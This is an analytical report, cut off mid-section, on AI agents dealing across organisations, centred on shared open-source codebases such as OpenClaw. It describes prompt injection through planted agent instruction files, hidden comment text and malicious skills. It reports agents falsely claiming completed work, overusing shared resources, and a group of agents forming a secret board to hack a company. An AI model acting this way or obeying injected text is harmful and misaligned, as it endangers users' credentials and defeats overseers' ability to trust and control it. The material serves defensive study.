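# AI agents working across organisations: shared codebases, procurement negotiation, and customer-service and booking agents

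## What changes when the other party's agent belongs to another organisation

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it work through a task in steps. It plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, observes the result and repeats. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* describes a chatbot as something that answers and waits, and an agent as something that responds to the outcomes of its own actions. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal sets a mandate, which limits the commitments the agent may make on its behalf, for instance with a spending ceiling.

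As an organisation's suppliers, partners and customers adopt agents, its own agents start to deal with counterparty agents, which are agents that the other party runs. For example, contributors from different organisations use their coding agents on the same codebase, a buyer's agent negotiates price and delivery with a supplier's agent, and a customer's agent contacts the service or booking agent of a company the customer already knows.

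*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for sorting dealings between different organisations' agents and the risks involved. The Australian AI Safety Institute commissioned the report from Gradient Institute and released it in August 2026 as its first publication. The report draws on published studies and conversations with industry and includes no new experiments, so it is better at showing where failures could arise than how often they do. It uses "plans" and "negotiates" to describe agents whose outputs follow patterns we would associate with planning or negotiating in a person, without claiming that the agents have understanding or intent.

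Two agents can affect each other through any channel that one writes to and the other reads, such as a message, an API call or a file in a shared folder. Ordinary prose is easy to misread, so a structured handoff replaces it with fixed fields that software can check. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty departure airport field would stop the booking until someone filled it in. But when two companies share a form, a field labelled "deadline" may mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver, a mismatch called semantic divergence.

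Free text also allows prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and other content in the same form and cannot reliably tell them apart.

### Three tiers and a grid

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. At the lowest tier, singular governance, one organisation deploys all the agents, sets their objectives and permissions, and controls the systems they run on. An insurer that passes claims through a chain of its own agents is at this tier. It can trust the agents to some extent because it knows where each came from.

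Under federated governance, each organisation governs its own agents, and all the organisations accept a shared framework. The framework covers legal matters (obligations, liability and disputes) and technical ones (message formats, identity checks and monitoring). One comparison is a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both sides follow rules set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) gives a business example: a company's agent places a purchase order with a supplier's agent under rules the two companies have already agreed.

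When agents meet in an open environment, no shared framework binds them. Solomon imagines an agent that browses websites for the best price on materials and encounters a sales agent, a pricing bot or something malicious. The agent cannot verify who is behind it, so distrust is the sensible default. Two findings from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provide some evidence for this, and Reid and colleagues cite both. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts at prompt injection in 72 hours, and researchers at the security firm Wiz could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

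Failures accumulate from tier to tier, so an organisation that joins a federated arrangement still has all the problems of running several agents internally, as well as those that come from other organisations' agents.

All three of the settings above can fall under federated governance. Within it, they differ in whether the participants set the rules by mutual agreement or a single mediating party sets them, and in whether the participants want the same outcome or each seeks its own advantage within the terms.

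| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants agree the rules** | Joint work on one codebase | A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent under a standing agreement |
| **One party sets the rules** | A service or booking agent and a customer's agent, under the company's terms of use | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace |

The fourth cell is the marketplace. Large retailers already use software that changes their prices many times a day in response to rivals, in a market where Amazon sets the rules. Sellers' agents in such a market don't need to communicate, because they can watch each other's prices. The failures that worry economists, such as prices drifting upward without any messages between sellers, come from the combined behaviour of many agents. In the other three cells, each party deals with a particular counterpart or at least works on the same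 thing as the others.

The grid is rough, and some of the examples that Reid and colleagues place on it don't fit neatly. They put freight-booking agents that negotiate carriers' rates in the cell for shared interests, although the carrier wants a high rate and the freight broker wants a low one. A customer in a refund dispute does not share the company's interests either. Reid and colleagues use the term "mixed-motive dynamics" for cases where both sides want the task to succeed but differ over how to divide the value. That probably describes most commercial dealings, which would make the distinction between the columns a matter of degree. The distinction between the rows is also unclear. In many open-source projects the maintainers write the rules and contributors must accept them or go elsewhere, and a very large buyer can dictate a "mutual" agreement to a small supplier. The cell is therefore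 a first guess at which failures to expect, and the details of the arrangement can prove it wrong.

### What the boundary takes away

Inside one organisation, a reviewer can read an agent's instructions, permissions and logs, and can test all the agents together before they go live. A reviewer can't do this with another organisation's agent, whose design, settings and current state stay hidden unless its owner discloses them. Each organisation's logs also cover only its own side, unless the two build shared logs and identity systems.

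An organisation may not know which language model the other party's agent runs on, and this matters because two companies that buy from the same few providers may have agents with the same blind spots. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated over 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A supplier's agent that confirms a buyer's reading of a contract is therefore a weaker check than an independent second opinion.

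The company also loses the power to stop the other agent. Reid and colleagues say human reviewers of in-house agents need authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to a tool and roll back staged actions. A supervising agent that shuts down should also shut down the sub-agents it launched. A company has none of these powers over its supplier's agent. It can disconnect its own agent and refuse further messages, but the supplier's agent carries on with whatever it has already received.

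Actions are also harder to reverse when they involve another organisation. Once a counterparty acts on an agreement by shipping goods, allocating stock or engaging a subcontractor, the first organisation cannot undo the commitment alone. It has to ask for cooperation, invoke a dispute clause or take legal action, all of which happen at human speed. A customer record sent to another organisation by mistake can arrive without the consent and confidentiality terms that originally applied to it, and the sender cannot make the recipient delete it.

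The importance of these losses depends on the setting. In a shared codebase, everyone can inspect a proposed change and a maintainer can revert it, so the loss is mainly in not knowing how the change came about and what the agent read before writing it. In procurement, the purpose of negotiating is to reach a commitment, and a bad one is expensive to get out of. A company's customer-service agent may hold account histories and payment details, so data is a greater concern there.

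Buyers have never been able to read the mind of a supplier's sales manager or fire him, so commerce relies on contracts, audits and reputation. Reid and colleagues accept that many methods for managing people carry over to agents, including scoped permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on counterparties, but they name several differences. Agents act faster than a person can intervene. A flaw in a specification repeats itself in every running copy, whereas human employees tend to make different mistakes. Dismissal and personal liability do not deter software. An agent may also read an instruction in a way no employee would, for example by ignoring a norm so obvious that nobody wrote it down. These differences seem to matter more as volume grows. Existing controls should work nearly as well as before for one large purchase that a manager signs off, but they are much less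 effective for thousands of small dealings that no person reads.

An organisation can also lack full sight and control of its own agents. In July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*, large groups of OpenAI's agents formed a secret message board and worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI governed all of those agents and was entitled to read their messages and shut them down, but this did not prevent the attack. An organisation that governs all the agents involved still has to build the monitoring it needs to use those rights.

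### Where the boundary is hard to place

Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to cover any unit of governing authority, down to a division or a team, so two departments of one firm, each with its own agents, could count as a federated arrangement. This is reasonable because departments do guard data from each other and pursue different targets. But if someone above both departments can quickly order either agent to stop and open both sets of logs, the firm has a coordination problem, and it can fix the losses described above by issuing instructions. The federated label fits much better where the departments are separate legal entities, or where the law forbids them to pool customer data.

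Agents can have opposed interests and still belong to the same organisation. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents acting for 69 employees bargained over the employees' belongings in an internal marketplace. They closed 186 deals worth over $4,000 in total, with no human intervention during the bargaining. Every agent had a different principal, and buyer and seller wanted different prices, but one company ran the marketplace and all the agents. Under the definition by governance, this is the lowest tier, and its results carry over only partly to dealings between firms.

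Under the same definition, an agent that a vendor runs inside a customer's firm does not count as crossing an organisational boundary. Reid and colleagues treat the firm and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so there is no second agent and nothing can go wrong between agents. This may be a little too simple, because the firm may be unable to see how the vendor trained or configured the model and depends on the vendor to fix it. That lack of visibility and control is a good part of the problem in the other cases too. Reid and colleagues leave these issues to guidance on single agents and suppliers. If the vendor's agent begins to consult other agents that the vendor runs for its own purposes, the firm is dealing with a counterparty.

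The help desk is the hardest case. A company designs a support agent for human customers and classes it under singular governance because it is the only agent the company knows of. Then a customer sends an AI browser, or a personal agent that runs on OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026. The system now includes an agent that the company neither chose nor controls. Reid and colleagues place the interaction under federated governance if the customer has logged in, has accepted the terms of use and can be relied on to keep them. Otherwise, they place it in the open environment. The company may be unable to tell which applies, or even to notice that a second agent is involved. It can offer a separate entrance for agents, but an undeclared agent can use the human one, and capable agents can increasingly solve the puzzles that websites use to screen out machines.

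This fits poorly with another claim in the same framework, that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there. The claim holds for procurement, where a company can choose whether to bargain with a supplier's agent. But a help desk can change tier because its customers decide to install agents. The company chose only to open a help desk to the public, probably years before anyone was thinking about agents.

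### How far deployment had gone

To learn how companies were using agents in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and startups that sell agents. Two patterns dominated. Companies used agents internally for productivity, on work that a person could review or a program could test, with coding the leading example. They also used narrow agents to serve customers, by answering queries from a handbook or turning submitted documents into structured data. Some of these customer-facing systems contain several agents, but a router typically passes the whole conversation to a specialist and takes no further part, so often only one agent is active at a time.

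Deliberate links between agents were rare. No organisation had yet been seen connecting agents across several of its business functions through explicit protocols. That finding covers only links within a single firm, but links between firms were probably no more common. Agents did interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and commercial coding agents launched helpers to work on parts of a task in parallel.

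When an agent did deal with another organisation, it usually dealt with a person there. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart with people representing its suppliers, and the freight agents mentioned earlier deal mostly with human carriers. This finding comes from the survey of named products, not from the consultations.

The consultations provide little evidence. The acknowledgements thank ten people, and the paper gives no count of firms or deployments. It describes the result as a snapshot of a fast-moving market rather than a forecast. Ten well-placed people could easily miss an unpublicised pilot in an industry none of them works in, and telecoms is not among the sectors the paper lists.

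One of the few public examples of deliberately connecting agents from two organisations comes from telecoms. TM Forum, an industry association that publishes technical standards for telecoms companies, showed it at its DTW25-Ignite event in a project led by Vodafone and Google Cloud. Vodafone had built an agent for its enterprise architects, who plan how the company's IT systems fit together. When an architect's question involves industry standards, that agent queries TM Forum's agent, AIVA. AIVA consults sub-agents that each cover particular standards, and returns advice such as which programming interfaces suit the job. The system uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives an agent a standard way to reach tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents interact with each other. The team also generated code automatically from Vodafone's requirements and TM Forum's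 specifications, and added audit trails and real-time failure detection.

The demonstration shows that the technical connection works, but it tests little else. TM Forum wants companies to use its standards and Vodafone wants to use them correctly, so their interests are about as closely aligned as they could be. AIVA's advice doesn't commit anyone to a purchase, and the main information that could leak is what Vodafone's questions reveal about its plans. The account is also TM Forum's own and includes no error rates or usage figures. In it, Lester Thomas of Vodafone praised the prospect of new engineers who have never heard of TM Forum adopting its standards with no effort, but those engineers would also be the least likely to notice if AIVA's advice were wrong.

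Accounts from later in 2026 show that the technical groundwork is spreading, but dealings between organisations' agents are still mostly demonstrations. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes A2A as an open standard that lets agents from different vendors discover each other, delegate tasks and exchange results, and reports that five of 22 AI firms have adopted it. Some existing use is within a single company. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, describe using A2A to connect parts of their own assistant. They would choose it again, but found that it does not carry the identity of the person who asked the question, a gap that would matter much more between organisations that don't know each other.

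Companies that sell AI agents have been cautious about claiming that agents can make binding deals. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (September 2026) says that agents that complete transactions are "not practical yet, even today", because people do not trust them to spend money or negotiate binding prices. The company's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (November 2026) describes a personal agent negotiating with a hotel's agent in a demonstration environment. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, December 2026), from the software company Salesforce, describes a buyer's assistant talking to three car dealerships' sales agents "in the near future". Vendors have every reason to announce that a market has arrived, so their reluctance to do so is some evidence that it has not. It does not rule out private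 arrangements between a company and its supplier, which neither would have much reason to publicise.

Progress is easier to see in consumer services. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made it. The Indian Express reports that Meta's personal assistant Muse passed 500,000 users in its first week and that OpenAI has launched a rival called Dots, but notes that agents still deal mainly with people, one at a time. If services like these, which answer email and book travel, keep growing, the most common contact between organisations involving agents may well be unplanned, with a customer's agent contacting a help desk designed for people.

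## Joint development on a shared codebase

When agents from different organisations work on one codebase, the contributors using them accept a common licence and the project's contribution rules. Maintainers decide which changes to accept. Reid and colleagues cite OpenClaw as a current example, because its contributors write much of its code with Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw's own agents.

OpenClaw's maintainers come from several organisations. GitHub, which hosts the project's code, interviewed people from Red Hat, smaller firms and the OpenClaw Foundation for *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Peter Steinberger started the project as a weekend experiment in November 2025. OpenAI later recruited him, and All Things Open's *OpenClaw* reports that the code was moving to an independent foundation, so no single employer can direct everyone who works on it.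 Less than three months after the first commit (a saved set of changes), Willison (2026) reported that the project had 10,000 commits from 600 contributors. By late August 2026 it had more than 80,000 commits.

A company that runs fifty coding agents on its own product has an easier job, because it controls them all and can divide the work in advance. A company that only installs OpenClaw, or edits a private copy of it, depends on the maintainers' work but isn't developing the code jointly with them, because its agents never edit the files that other contributors' agents are changing.

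Everyone in a joint project wants the software to work, but each contributor also wants their own change merged. That second goal causes much of the trouble described below.

### From issue to release

A change usually starts with an issue, a public report of a bug or a request for a feature. Any agent can read the issue, but it can't see who else has started work on it without saying so. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) found that more than ten people independently tried to add the same search service to OpenClaw, and six fixed the same bug. Two of those bug fixes had identical titles and arrived 94 minutes apart. Under OpenClaw's contribution guide, people should discuss new features before building them, which is likely to expose some of the duplication, but they can submit small fixes without discussing them first.

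The contributor's agent then works on a branch, a separate line of edits that starts from a snapshot of the code. Nobody else's agent can see the branch until the contributor publishes it, and the main version keeps changing in the meantime.

When the work is ready, the contributor opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the branch into the main version. Everyone, including other agents, can read the proposed lines and the description, but the agent's instructions and intermediate work stay with the contributor. Steinberger encourages contributors to attach the transcript of their session with the agent, because it shows how they arrived at the change. This helps, but a contributor can omit the transcript or edit it first.

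Automated tests run on the pull request next, often along with security scanners. OpenClaw uses several scanners, and a tool called ClawSweeper sorts the incoming issues and pull requests. The tests show how the change behaves with the code already in the project, but not normally with other changes still waiting in the queue.

Then a maintainer reviews the change and accepts it, rejects it or asks for revisions. OpenClaw's maintainers often rewrite a promising pull request themselves instead of sending it back. Some also have an agent do a first review, so one organisation's agent may check code written by another's without any record of why it was written that way.

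A merge changes the main version for everyone and leaves every other open pull request based on an outdated copy. The agents behind those requests won't notice the change unless someone has them update their branches. The maintainers later package the code as a release. They can reverse a bad merge in minutes, but anyone who has installed a release that includes it keeps the bad version until they update.

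### When two good changes make a bad one

Git, the software that performs most merges, compares text. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish three kinds of conflict between two changes. In a textual conflict, both changes edit the same lines, or one deletes a file that the other has edited, and git stops the merge until the conflict is resolved. In a build conflict, git merges the text but the result won't compile. In a semantic conflict, the merged program compiles and runs, but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions.

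Here is a semantic conflict in a few lines of Python:

```python
# Main version
def timeout():
    return 30              # seconds

# Pull request A changes the unit and updates every existing caller
def timeout():
    return 30_000          # milliseconds

# Pull request B adds a new file, written against the main version
def retry_delay():
    return timeout()       # expects seconds

def test_retry_delay():
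    assert retry_delay() == 30
```

A's tests pass because A has updated every caller on its branch, and B's test passes because `timeout()` still returns 30 on B's branch. The two requests change different files, so git merges them without reporting a conflict, and B's test then fails in the combined code. If B had no test, the program would wait 30,000 seconds, more than eight hours, before retrying. This is semantic divergence within a single project, because the two contributors' agents assume different units for the same function.

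The usual remedy is to update the second branch after the first merge and run all the tests again. This requires an extra test run for each merge, and it catches only the clashes that some test covers.

Conflicts also grow faster than the number of changes, because each new change can conflict with every change already open. With *n* open changes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has a 2% chance of conflicting, ten open changes make 45 pairs and 0.9 expected conflicts, while fifty make 1,225 pairs and 24.5 expected conflicts, about 27 times as many. For a contributor with one open change, the expected number of conflicts with other contributors' work rises from 0.18 to 0.98.

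The 2% is only an illustration, and measured rates look higher. Xu and colleagues used *AIDev* (2026), a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents, and analysed the 33,596 requests from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same project. The researchers replayed the merge for one overlapping pair per project. Merging in Git produced a textual conflict in 19.8% of 601 pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of 115 pairs from different products. About 42% of the conflicts were structural: one change deleted a file that the other had edited, or both created the same file with different contents. If the lower rate held for every pair in a project, ten open changes would produce about nine conflicts.

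Xu and colleagues conclude that agents lack even basic awareness of parallel work. Their study can't establish this because it has no comparison with human pull requests, and people working in parallel also make conflicting changes. The higher rate between different products doesn't measure what happens between organisations, because people at different organisations may both use Codex, and one developer may use both Codex and Cursor. The data end in July 2025, before OpenClaw existed.

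*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 pull requests by agents against the main version of each project and found that 27.67% conflicted. The sample leaves out every request that maintainers had merged, so it probably overstates the conflict rate for agents' work as a whole. Larger requests conflicted more often, with the rate rising from 9.9% for those that changed about two lines to nearly 30% for those that changed about 25. A project that asks for small changes is therefore likely to get fewer conflicts as well as easier reviews.

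### Whether agents can coordinate if they talk

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do better when they can communicate, using 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same code. The agents work in separate copies, see only their own assignment and can send each other free-text messages at any time. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. As a baseline, a single agent builds both features.

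Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages between agents did not significantly improve the success rate, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them and most of the models had fewer merge conflicts as a result. Khatua and colleagues attribute this to the messages settling where each agent would edit but not what the code should do. In one case, the agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values that their functions would use. As in the timeout example, changes like these can merge cleanly and still be incompatible.

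The team also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had told the other it would do. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it complete, but the merged code had no such check. Its partner couldn't verify the claim because it couldn't see the other branch. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as a direct question that got no answer.

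CooperBench is harder than a real project in some ways. Its tasks use features chosen to overlap, and even the reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of them. The agents also get no second attempt after the merge, whereas maintainers merge changes one at a time, so the second contributor can see the first change and adapt to it. The benchmark is easier in that each agent has exactly one partner and a direct line to it, while the agents of two strangers on GitHub often have neither. The models date from 2025 and have since been replaced, so I would not rely on the 25% figure. The finding about unverifiable claims should hold for longer, because it results as much from agents working on separate branches as from weak models. An agent can give its partner something to check by pasting the actual function signature into a message.

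### How agents' pull requests fare

Most of what researchers know about agents' contributions to real projects comes from AIDev, a dataset whose full version holds 932,791 pull requests. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev identifies agents' pull requests by the accounts agents use, labels that agent platforms add and data attached to commits. It therefore misses pull requests in which contributors submit pasted agent code under their own names.

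Estimates of how often maintainers accept AI agents' pull requests depend heavily on which requests a study counts. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for GitHub Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68.0% for Copilot, counting only closed requests that had a review or comment from someone other than their creator. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed requests, or 61%, in projects with at least 500 stars. About one in nine of those closed requests had no human comment.

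Maintainers accept agents' pull requests somewhat less often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) sums up earlier work that found this gap within the same popular projects. It also cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues, which compared requests by the same developers to the same projects and found that those made with Claude Code still had a lower merge rate than the others. Researchers who read through the rejections found that the most common reasons were that reviewers had abandoned the request, that it duplicated another, or that it failed its build or tests. The first two have more to do with the number of requests than with the quality of the code.

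OpenClaw's merge rate is far below the 83%. Bathija found that the project went from two pull requests a week in December 2025 to 3,400 a week by February 2026, while the share that maintainers merged fell from about 48% to under 9.3%. His employer, Greptile, sells automated review of pull requests and benefits if the problem looks large, although anyone can count requests in a public project. The gap probably reflects who submits the requests. Much of AIDev may consist of developers using agents on projects they already work on, and some agents start only when a maintainer assigns them an issue. OpenClaw's requests came largely from people the maintainers had never dealt with. Maintainers merged 8.2% of requests from first-time contributors, compared with 18.6% from people with more than five requests.

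A low acceptance rate can still amount to a lot of accepted work. Nine per cent of 3,400 is about 300 merges a week, up from about one a week previously in the same project.

Evidence on review time is thinner. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) measures the time from when a request is opened to when it is merged or closed, so a request that waits three weeks for a two-minute review counts as three weeks. This shows how long contributors wait, but gives little indication of how much work they create for maintainers.

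### Maintainers' attention as a commons

Maintainers' attention is a shared resource that each contributor has reason to overuse. Suppose a change takes the contributor effort *c* to produce, brings them a benefit *b* if it is merged, and has a probability *p* of being merged. Submitting it makes sense for the contributor whenever *pb* is greater than *c*. The contributor can ignore the effort of reviewing it, *r*, because the maintainers do the reviewing. When people wrote code by hand, *c* was high enough to discourage most hopeless attempts. An agent brings *c* close to zero, so even a 9% chance of a merge is worth taking. One OpenClaw contributor opened 106 pull requests in a day, with a median gap of three seconds.

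Meanwhile *r* has hardly changed, because a review still takes a person about as long as it ever did, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. If each of OpenClaw's 3,400 weekly requests needed only ten minutes, reviewing them would take 567 hours a week, or about 14 people working full time. The pressure extends well beyond OpenClaw, since merged pull requests across GitHub nearly doubled in a year, according to Mitchell (2026) in *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers*.

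Language models also overuse shared resources in simulations. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which agents live off a resource that regrows, such as fish in a lake. Each month, every agent decides how much to take. If they take too much, the stock collapses for good, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by holding back. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the set-up as five agents running the same model and submitting their harvests privately. According to Reid and colleagues' summary of the results, models given neutral instructions quickly used up the resource in most runs, even though a sustainable strategy was available.

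One variant of GovSim adds a line to each agent's instructions, warning that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The warning targets a suspected cause of the collapse, the models' failure to work out the long-term effect of their choices. A coding agent normally gets no such warning. Its principal asks it to fix a bug, and the state of the maintainers' queue isn't part of the task.

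GovSim's lake is an imperfect analogy for maintainers' attention. Nobody owns the lake, but maintainers control their project and can refuse contributions. Pull requests are public, unlike GovSim's private harvests, so anyone can see who is taking up too much attention. That attention also doesn't collapse at a sharp threshold. Maintainers get tired, good changes wait longer, and eventually some people may quit. GovSim gives a reason to expect that agents won't hold back unprompted, but it can't be used to predict how much a given project will suffer.

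The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had kept going for generations, and found that shared resources need not collapse. Reid and colleagues draw three conditions from the classical work on commons: monitoring, enforceable quotas, and sanctions that start small and grow with repeated offences. Ostrom also stressed clear limits on who may use the resource and a say for users in making the rules. Voluntary restraint alone is a poor substitute for these measures, because a contributor who holds back leaves more of the queue to those who don't.

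### Limits, disclosure and bans

Most of what projects did in 2026 corresponds to one of Ostrom's conditions, whether or not that was the intention. The first changes limited who could contribute. In February, GitHub let projects switch off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators (Danjou, *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*). The project behind the drawing tool tldraw had already decided to close all pull requests from outsiders. Its creator, Steve Ruiz, asked why he would want other people's code if writing it was now the easy part.

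GitHub (2026) then introduced a setting in June that caps how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the cap must close one or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub extended the setting so that an organisation can apply one limit to all its projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

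A cap of three requests per person would have stopped the contributor with 106 requests at the third, but it would not have stopped the ten people who each tried to add the same search service, since each was within the limit. The total can still grow with the number of contributors. The cap does give contributors a reason to avoid careless requests, because anyone who fills their slots with poor changes has no room for a good one.

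Sanctions vary more. Ghostty, a terminal program, permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code and puts their names on a public list. This is much harsher than the gradual penalties in Ostrom's cases. Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, also built Vouch, a system in which nobody can contribute until someone vouches for them. He hopes that projects with similar values will eventually share these decisions. A newcomer who misjudges one change could then lose access to several projects at once.

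Removing rewards is another approach. The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, which had paid out over $100,000 in seven years, after fewer than 5% of reports turned out to be real. Hackaday's *What About The Droid Attack On The Repos?* (2026) points out that the developer Jeff Geerling offers no bounties and has the same problem, so rewards can't be the whole explanation.

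In its guide, OpenClaw still welcomes AI-written changes if the contributor marks them as such and states how well they tested them. Steinberger says that he doesn't care who wrote the code, only whether the contributor thought about the feature. That seems the right thing to ask for, but maintainers can't easily check it. In PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*, Rémi Verschelde, a maintainer of Godot, says he has to second-guess every newcomer's request several times a day. When he asks people whether they used AI, they reply that they used it only to write the description because their English is poor, which is presumably true for some of them.

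Outright bans on AI-written code have the same difficulty, because they bind only people who admit to using AI, and a careless contributor can say nothing. They also exclude useful work. Vincent Koc, one of OpenClaw's maintainers, says that a good share of the first-time changes they merged came from people who aren't developers and had a specific problem to solve. Closing a project to outsiders has a similar drawback, since a user with no connection to it can no longer contribute a fix for a bug they find. Hackaday accepts this but doubts that much is lost if the user was only going to point an agent at the problem. I think that underrates the user, who may be the only person to have encountered the bug and can test whether the fix works. But a clear bug report would provide most of that value, and a maintainer could give it to their own agent.

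Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, objects to the whole approach on different grounds. Limits reduce the volume of contributions but don't address trust, and some of the worst malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted. He thinks the real shortage is of capacity to review changes and manage permissions. Verschelde makes a similar point when he asks for money to pay more maintainers.

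Automated review is the cheaper way to add capacity, and projects already use it heavily. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents. Automated review works well for failed tests, duplicates and known types of flaw, but it is weaker on questions of judgement, especially if the reviewing agent runs on the same model as the one that wrote the code. Agents could sensibly filter out the obvious rejects, leaving people to review the rest.

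### Who vouches for the code

Maintainers also need to know that the project may legally use the code they merge. Many projects ask each contributor to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, but maintainers rarely check this.

A contributor's assurance that they have the right to submit code is less reliable when an agent wrote it. People who write a function themselves generally know whether they copied it, but someone who asked an agent for it doesn't know whether the model reproduced training data that carries an incompatible licence. A second problem arises in countries such as the United States, where copyright requires a human author. If no person wrote enough of a change, there may be no copyright in it, and a licence that relies on copyright would be hard to enforce for that part of the code.

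Projects have settled on holding a person responsible for each change. asyncutils' *AI Usage Policy*, from a small software library, requires every contribution to come from a human who understands it and takes full responsibility for it, on the grounds that a language model can't be held accountable. This gives the maintainers someone to contact when something breaks, but it doesn't help that person know where the code came from. If the contributor works for a company, the company may own the work and may also have to authorise the contribution, but the maintainers see only a username.

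Projects disagree about whether to record an agent's part in a change. OpenClaw asks contributors to mark AI-assisted pull requests. ZeroClaw, which also welcomes AI help, tells contributors not to credit AI tools in their commits, though they may credit human co-authors. One argument for ZeroClaw's rule is that credit should go to someone who can take responsibility. The drawback is that if a model turned out to have copied licensed code, ZeroClaw would have to rely on its contributors' memories to find the affected changes, while OpenClaw could search its history for the marked ones.

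## Attacks and pressure on a shared codebase

To fix a bug, a coding agent may read much more of a repository (a project's store of files, history and discussion) than its code, including the bug report, the comments under it, the documentation and a file of standing instructions that the project keeps for agents. Strangers can write or propose changes to all of these. A sentence planted in a bug report could once, at worst, mislead a person, but it can now trigger a command because the agent reading it may be able to run programs, sometimes on servers that may have access to the keys used to publish the project's releases.

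The most direct way to attack a coding agent is through its instruction file, since agents are built to follow it. OpenAI's Codex looks for AGENTS.md, and Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a malicious AGENTS.md, written to look like ordinary engineering guidelines, that the firm Forever Security found on a customer's computer. When Forever tested it, Codex followed its instruction to install a package in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code was harder to fool, but a file the researchers wrote got it to send its traffic through an attacker's server about half the time.

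Those tests used a Downloads folder. In a shared project, a contributor can propose a change to the same kind of file, and if a maintainer merges it, the agents of everyone working on the project may load the changed file. Maintainers therefore have to review these files as strictly as code, which slows down text-only changes that used to be among the easiest to merge.

Comments can also contain text that people don't see, because GitHub hides anything inside certain markers when it displays a page. An agent that reads the raw text receives all of it. Head Topics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」* reports on a study by researchers at the security company Radware and the Technion in Israel, who found 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI in issues, pull requests and comments. About 67% were development teams' notes to their own agents, and 43 texts, or 2%, were attacks on other people's agents. The attackers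 most often aimed to steal credentials. A project could strip out hidden text before its agents read anything, but that would also remove the teams' notes. Stripping it only from outsiders' posts would preserve more of them.

Scanners that look for malicious code can miss injected instructions and misleading tool descriptions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) covers a survey by Ox Security that included agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent instructions for particular tasks. Of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained injected instructions or misleading tool descriptions, and none ran code on installation. Ox sells security products. Its figures cover only skills it had already flagged, so they don't show how common bad skills are.

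### From an issue to a release

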